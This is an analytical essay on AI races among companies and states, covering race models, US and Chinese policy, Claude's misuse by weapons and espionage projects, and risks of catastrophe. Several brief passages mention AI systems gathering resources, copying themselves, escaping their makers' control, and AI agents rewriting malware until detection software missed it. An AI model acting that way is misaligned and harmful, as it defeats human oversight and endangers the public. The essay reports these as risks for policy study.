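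American export controls are one reason. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and the American government tightened the rules in response. New limits on one of these chips, the H20, interrupted official Nvidia sales to China in 2025, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power. In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export it, according to Epoch AI. 何 reports that the controls were still limiting China's supply of advanced chips in October 2026.

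Smugglers get around some of these restrictions. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* looks for signs of smuggling in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying the same goods differently.

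Smuggling on this scale would not change the balance between the two countries. A hundred thousand H100s would be about a tenth of what Chinese companies officially own and a fiftieth of Google's stock. But 18 smuggled chips could be enough for an armed group to run a copy of Kimi K3. Export controls are therefore much better at slowing the training of large models than at preventing their use.

Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the best public models despite having far less compute. They can rent chips in other countries, which aren't counted in figures on chip ownership, and following a leader's methods usually takes fewer resources than discovering them. The American advantage in compute probably matters more for how many experiments a company can try and how many copies of a finished model it can run.

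### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer than three months. If a company's internal model were four months ahead of its public one, the lag would be seven months, and time horizons would differ by a factor of 3.9 instead of 1.8.

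A company can also use its best internal model to help build the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this speeds up research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the assessment's main finding, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders have little chance to check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it needed to keep it from competitors.

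If the estimate is right and rivals cannot match the speed-up, the company with the best internal model could extend its lead. A state that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own AI research if it had enough compute to run the experiments.

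## Why rivals who fear disaster may still cut safety

Rivals can all want to avoid a disaster and still take risks that make one likely, because each also fears losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*, and much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes it.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its talent, money and ideas) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

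A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams who know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d. If the follower accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Overtaking is therefore better when

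s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of d/e, but any higher level gives the follower a reason to overtake. If d/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 60%. Even then, the leader's expected payoff is only 0.4 and the follower's 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both teams had kept to complete safety.

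Teams can get into this position gradually. Suppose enmity is 1, the gap is 0.2 and both teams start at complete safety, which is 1. The follower drops to 0.79 and takes the lead. The leader drops to 0.98 and takes it back, so the follower drops to 0.77. This goes on until the follower has no precautions left and the leader is at 0.2.

Enmity, e, is the ratio of how bad defeat is to how bad disaster is. A team that comes to fear disaster more has a lower e, even if it dislikes its rival as much as ever. If disaster is five times as bad as defeat, e is 0.2, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 can be completely safe. Fear of disaster makes teams more careful only to the extent that it outweighs their fear of losing.

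### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues then treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so teams gain little by cutting safety. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
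|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. Each team then cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows that it will face the extra risk if it wins. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking more risk. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the teams. Two teams that discover they are almost level cut nearly all their precautions, while a leader that discovers it is far ahead can keep its precautions in place.

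The table shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, so the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is too strong. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public knowledge is usually safer, except when a small lead is almost enough to decide the race.

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut safety in these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

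*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Few of them could afford to train a frontier model today, so the number of serious competitors is much smaller. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more companies share an industry's resources, they spend more of them on speed and less on safety.

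### From the model to real rivals

The model applies to real developers only if the winner takes nearly everything, safety work slows development, a disaster would hurt everyone, and no one can enforce an agreement to be careful.

The belief that one state could take everything depends on superintelligence giving it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that this would require a sudden leap in AI capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for instance by preventing an enemy from retaliating. So far, rivals have usually caught up with new models within months, although AI that speeds up its own development could change this.

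A company in second place can still make money, and it can overtake the leader. Anthropic began several years after OpenAI, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as now beating OpenAI "at its own game". So "winner takes all" is a poor description of the present AI market, though it might describe a future one in which the first company to automate its research leaves the others behind.

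There is better evidence that safety measures slow rivals down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of President Eisenhower, who allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This let them respond even if they lost contact with Washington, but he knew that an officer's mistake might start a nuclear war. A company that delays a model for testing loses sales, and the computers and researchers it assigns to safety can't also work on new abilities.

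Companies can sometimes profit from safety because customers may prefer a product they trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped this kind of competition would produce a "race to the top". By September 2026, however, he had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was not enough and that companies must also slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI improves faster while safety research advances at the same yearly rate, researchers will have made less safety progress by the time any given ability arrives.

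An engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable superintelligence could harm every country, but many accidents mainly harm whoever took the risk. Stafford and colleagues note that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people in the United States during the Second World War, when the US military was rushing to adopt new aircraft. *To regulate or not* (2019) models AI races in which a disaster harms only the developer who ignored safety. In such races, developers have one less reason to hurry, because they do not need to win to protect themselves from a reckless rival.

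Companies have a different reason to underestimate shared danger. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would be an external cost, meaning that it would fall on people who do not profit from the activity. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but the company's accounts do not include the lives of people who never bought its products. A government that values its citizens' lives has more to lose, although a leader who expects defeat to end their rule may still take the risk.

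Agreements are hardest to enforce between states, which have no authority above them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest a pact that could sometimes enforce itself. The leading state would share other discoveries for as long as the lagging state did not pursue the dangerous technology, so the lagging state would lose that benefit if it cheated.

Governments can impose the same rules on every company in their own country. Without such rules, a careful company may lose to a careless one. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI progress together.

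Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September essay (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). It was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Karpf objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A general slowdown could help a leader keep its lead. But a leader also has more room than its rivals to take precautions, so the proposal is not bad just because Amodei could benefit from it.

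An agreement among American companies would still leave out their foreign competitors. In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies stopped, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

### How safer technology can increase the danger

Stafford and colleagues show that better safety research can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states gradually learn about a new military technology. At any time, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough can learn to deploy the technology without any risk.

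In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. Both states use the most powerful version immediately if each attempt to use it carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can be willing to wait. Above 20%, the leader can be willing to wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version, which has a 5% risk.

Now suppose researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. Both states then stop waiting, and the total probability of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. This assumes that the other values in the example stay the same and that the states had previously settled on the safest strategy available to them. The effect is called risk compensation, and it also occurs when drivers with better brakes go faster. Further improvements would reduce the total again, but it would take a great deal of progress to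 make up for the lost caution.

Making autonomous weapons safer could plausibly increase the danger they pose. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers were holding back fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use while the remaining risk was still large. But if states would deploy a technology anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high, making it safer does reduce the danger.

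In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model with known capabilities, the danger is greatest when teams are almost level. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal if enmity is high and its existing technology has a fair chance of working. Such a laggard gambles because it expects to lose otherwise, whereas if it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. A laggard with little chance of winning usually waits, so helping it catch up would increase the risk.

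*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a game face much smaller consequences than a government or a company's board, so the experiment provides some evidence that rivals are tempted to cut safety, but weaker evidence of how often real leaders would do it.

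### Would winning be worth it?

Katzke and Futerman challenge the idea that a state should race to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind proposals for an American superintelligence project: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous for three reasons.

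One danger is war. If an American superintelligence would leave China or Russia defenceless, either might attack American data centres before the project to build it was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to hide the project, but a project of the necessary size would be very difficult to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but they would expect this only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

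A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, so the makers would have very little time to develop ways to control it.

Even a system that obeyed its operators could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

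Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. States would not need perfect inspections to trust each other that much. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that other countries could see, though they acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites.

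The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If a government valued victory at 12, it would race regardless of what its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman avoid this by assuming that states value security more than dominance and arguing that victory would be dangerous even for the winner. Their argument would not persuade a government that wanted to dominate or thought the dangers were small.

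Even a state that only wants to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. In another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore accepts the 10% risk. If it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%, it would hold back.

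### When rivals would slow down

More recent papers model how much danger it would take to change rivals' behaviour. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They treat the idea that catastrophe could be worse than defeat as new, but Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows for it whenever e is below 1.

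They more usefully distinguish four outcomes. If catastrophe seems bad enough, both states pause. If it seems much less important than losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, depending on the conditions, either each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In that last case, a responsible leader can't end the race by setting an example.

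In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow AI development without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed. Companies can develop AI faster than that, but once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. They can avoid the risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

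Suppose that profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both companies raced than if both paced. Suppose also that a company whose rival was going to race anyway would gain 20 points by racing too. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcomes are roughly as follows:

- Below 10% a year, lasting cooperation on pacing is impossible.
- Between 10% and 20%, the companies may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
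- Above 20%, pacing is still stable but an all-out race is not.

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much risk a company might accept if it counted only its own profits. A 9% annual chance of catastrophe would not make these two slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would cooperate more easily if they also counted society's losses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a worse result in their own model, where companies in a large enough market race even though each expects that achieving AGI would harm it more than help it.

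Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of risk, pacing works only if the rival would notice soon enough. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers companies that would each stop if the other did. When they cannot reliably see whether the other has stopped, each may carry on in the hope that its rival will give up first.

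Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report on models before release. A report showing that a rival has kept its promise to slow down would give a team a reason to do the same. But the same report could easily reveal that the rival is almost level, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that this knowledge can make a team cut safety.

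## The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments may want different things from AI, whereas the rivals in most models of an AI race want the same prize. American officials describe AI as a contest for world dominance, while Chinese officials describe it mainly as a way to modernise the economy. Both governments accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, but neither has a national law requiring developers to show that a new AI model could not help cause a catastrophe.

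### What Washington wants and fears

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The first of its 30 headings is about removing regulation. Others cover exporting American AI to allies, using more AI in the armed forces, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

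*America's AI Action Plan* addresses risks as well as speed, with headings on biosecurity, testing frontier models for national security risks, and research into how AI systems work and how to control them. These measures could help officials find dangers and defend against them, but would not give officials the power to stop a company from releasing a model. In December 2025 Trump followed the plan with an order on overriding state AI laws, according to *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lathrop GPM.

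Senior officials in the United States and China became more worried about AI in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are unusually good at hacking, using secret tests that the agency and others design. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before they share such a model with other trusted partners. They can refuse, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

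The order deals with cyberattacks and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that AI models can find unknown flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House suddenly postponed that draft after it had already invited AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump eventually signed asks for more time than some companies wanted, but they can refuse to give any access.

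王 (2026), writing in a Chinese defence newspaper, suspected that the scheme would not stay voluntary. Once a government standard existed, *美发布新版人工智能行政令* argued, companies would be under pressure to prove that their models met it. The article also describes the order as serving American AI hegemony. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. American officials may be acting on their fear of cyberattacks more firmly than the June order suggests, but the public cannot check how well they are doing so.

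The administration is much less willing to accept rules from international bodies. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. This did not rule out agreements between individual governments, and in May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. But Trump still claimed in September that stronger regulation could help China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

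### What Beijing wants and fears

China's AI Plus policy, which its State Council published in August 2025, is more about using AI than inventing it. The government wants take-up of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in areas such as industry, science and public administration. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change.

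In its current five-year plan, from March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the phrase may not refer to machines that outperform people. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the country's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

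Chinese officials have openly described extreme dangers from AI. A standards committee under the country's internet regulator issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers the danger that AI will make it easier to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI systems will gather resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control.

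However, the framework is only guidance, and the rules that companies must obey mostly govern AI content shown to the public. Since 2023, developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion have needed a government security assessment before launching them. The chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and not encourage people to overthrow the state. The United States officially has no compulsory check before release, but China's is better suited to protecting the Communist Party from criticism than people from an engineered disease.

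Beijing's treatment of open-weight models is better evidence of its priorities. It let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the model's hacking ability, which it probably would not have done if it expected open models to cause a catastrophe soon. According to ABC News, China is pursuing worldwide adoption of its cheaper, open models, while American companies concentrate on the most powerful systems.

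Abroad, China calls for more global governance of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government hoped to base in Shanghai, and Chinese officials have repeatedly asked for the United Nations to play a central role. Such bodies could help countries deal with shared dangers. They would also give China more influence over the rules. They would constrain China little unless they could inspect Chinese laboratories, which Li did not offer to allow.

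### Is there a race to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2025 paper in which Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He warns that the story could come true because people believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related argument that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

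Some of the people who promote the story of an AI race with China gain from it, so their claims need independent evidence, even though they may be right. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

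The strongest evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build superintelligence would probably require. Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. This comparison is less convincing, because Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

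Others think the race is real. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. Alibaba, a leading Chinese company, is already using AI to speed up its AI research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's engineers used Claude to improve the environments in which they train models and to research new model designs, as well as to copy Claude's abilities.

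The evidence about Chinese officials is weaker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China and a Reuters report that the government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both suggest that the Chinese government considers AI extremely valuable, but a government that saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity would also invest in it and protect its experts.

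American officials don't agree on the goal either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But Trump adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said that winning meant having the world use American technology. The decision to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China fits Sacks's idea much better than it fits an all-out race to superintelligence.

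The public evidence therefore suggests that companies in both countries are racing each other and that their governments are competing for economic and military advantage. It does not show that Beijing is directing a programme to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme is possible, but its size would make it as hard to hide as an American one.

Even a false belief that a rival is racing could be dangerous. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepts a 10% risk of disaster because it puts the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 20%. If the real chance were 5%, the United States would have had reason to hold back, and would be racing only because of its mistake. Chinese planners could make the same calculation about the United States, and they would have better evidence, because the White House has announced that it is racing.

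There are small signs that American efforts to stay ahead of China are making it harder to win Chinese support for AI safety measures. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained about the American plan's opening words on a race for global dominance, saying they made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down was received similarly because he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* compared his proposals to a Cold War playbook.

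### Two weapons projects that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two China-based weapons projects that used its models in spite of its ban on Chinese customers.

One user was designing a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude helped the user write a specification for the fire control system, which aims the weapon and times its response, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. The user had Claude criticise each draft of the proposal as a hostile expert, then revised it. The user also had Claude compare the system with American ones, using public information. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and hoped to sell the system to the navy, but it could not identify the person or organisation.

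The other user built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and expanded it to about 16 modules over 12 versions. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming flights to them over several days. It also modelled the American Patriot and THAAD missile defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early warning radar and major air bases. Anthropic describes the user as a defence researcher with links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

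The Taiwan targets are alarming, but they are weak evidence that China's leaders have decided to attack. Beijing has long refused to rule out using force against Taiwan, and armies plan for many wars they never fight. Anthropic does not report that commanders ordered or adopted the software. The academy belongs to the armed forces, so some state involvement is likely. The torpedo project could have been a company's attempt to win a contract.

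The cases are better evidence of what Chinese defence researchers want and can get. The researchers found American AI useful enough that they evaded a ban to use it. The second user had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so losing access to Claude would not necessarily have ended the project.

The American armed forces use commercial models with permission, so their work would not appear in a report on misuse. These cases therefore do not show that China is using AI for weapons more than the United States is.

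### Four routes to catastrophe

Hurried development is more dangerous in the United States than in China for now, because American companies have most of the compute and the most capable models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Vice President Vance fears a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. means People's Republic of China). Chinese developers add to the pressure by staying a few months behind. If companies disagree about whether a powerful system is safe, the least careful one can decide for everybody by releasing it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

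**Military automation** could turn a crisis into a war before leaders have time to think. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intended, so he was accepting that some military systems might not do so. China's armed forces officially aim for "intelligentised" warfare, and the air-defence software suggests what this might involve.

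Nuclear weapons are the most serious concern. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, especially one that was falling behind its rivals. The Soviet Union, for example, built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

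AI could also cause a war without controlling any weapons. Governments can count a rival's missiles and aircraft, but its AI is much harder to measure, so both sides might expect to win a war over Taiwan. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Even if he is right, leaders might wrongly believe that their missiles were vulnerable and fire them early.

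**Cyber operations** by both countries are a danger. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt those services in a future conflict. China denied it. The United States also has formidable hackers, and it has easier access to the best AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign, which it attributed to China, that used Claude to automate much of an attack. By September 2026 the company was seeing criminals and lone individuals use similar methods.

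A cyberattack could kill millions of people by starting or worsening a war. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military systems, or it might mistake spying for preparation for a nuclear strike. A cyberattack would be unlikely to kill that many people by itself, because engineers can usually restore power and water.

China clearly poses the greater danger of **entrenching a government** with AI. The Communist Party already censors the internet and watches citizens on a huge scale, and AI could let it do both with fewer loyal officials. The user with suspected army links who had Claude analyse camera footage was attempting this kind of surveillance. If such systems made organised opposition permanently impossible, the catastrophe would be existential.

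American courts, elections and a free press make it harder for anyone to rule permanently, but superintelligence could weaken them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

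### What each would lose

An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an uncontrollable superintelligence could kill enormous numbers of people in both the United States and China. The two countries are almost equally exposed to these dangers.

The two countries' leaders differ more in what defeat would mean for them. If the United States fell behind China, it would lose power and prestige, and its president might lose an election. Chinese Communist Party leaders might expect to lose everything. Aschenbrenner's strategy seems to require the United States either to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or to disarm China and overthrow its government. A Chinese leader who took this seriously might consider an American victory as bad as an AI disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is an enmity of 1, the most dangerous level.

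Americans can think this way too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials could accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

The Chinese Communist Party's concern with political control could make it more careful about AI as well as more reckless. Its leaders want AI that strengthens their rule, and their censorship shows that they will restrict a profitable technology if it threatens them. They would have good reason to stop a Chinese company from building a system that nobody could control, since it could end Party rule just as an American victory would. The same concern would make them reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

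## Russia and other states behind the frontier

Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but it cannot train a frontier model. In the models of AI races, a competitor with almost no chance of winning has little to gain by cutting safety to move faster. A state in this position can instead steal or copy what the leaders have built, buy from an ally, disrupt the leaders' work, rely on its nuclear weapons, or press for international limits.

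### How far behind Russia is

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". By 2022, sanctions had damaged Russia's chances of being that leader (Vanian, 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*). Russian news outlets gave conflicting accounts of what Putin said at a Moscow AI conference on 26 November 2026. RBC (2026) reported that he revised his earlier remark, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, while Infox (2026) reported that he repeated it.

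His fear of depending on foreigners is clearer. Infox quotes him as saying that nobody abroad should be able to press a button and make everything in Russia stop working. The newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that he also wants developers to train models on Russian values, which he called a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking". The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the Kremlin also hopes AI will raise productivity and make up for a shortage of workers.

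The two main Russian developers are Sberbank, a state-owned bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, an internet company that makes YandexGPT. In November 2025 a senior Sberbank executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China and that he expected the gap to grow, according to The Kathmandu Post (2025). His assessment covered his own bank's products, and users of a Russian-language ranking were less favorable, placing the best Russian model 25th, behind old versions of ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

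A lack of chips is the main obstacle. The same report found that Russia's recorded imports of AI chips had fallen 84% from their pre-war level. Russia built its supercomputers before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and has no advanced chip factories of its own, according to a Reuters report on the Charter97 website (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* puts all Russian companies' combined budget for AI hardware at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company expected to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, more than 250 times as much, though not all of it in AI.

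*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) attributes Russia's lag in AI more to its institutions than to sanctions. Russian courts do not reliably protect owners from the state, so founders take their businesses elsewhere. The creator of Yandex, for example, now has a company in the Netherlands that rents computing power to Microsoft. This helps explain why talent leaves, but it can't fully explain the lag, because China also concentrates power in a few hands and is only months behind the frontier.

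### Stealing and copying

Russia's intelligence services are among the few organisations that could plausibly steal a frontier model. Anthropic describes an espionage operation consistent with public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers used Claude at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it.

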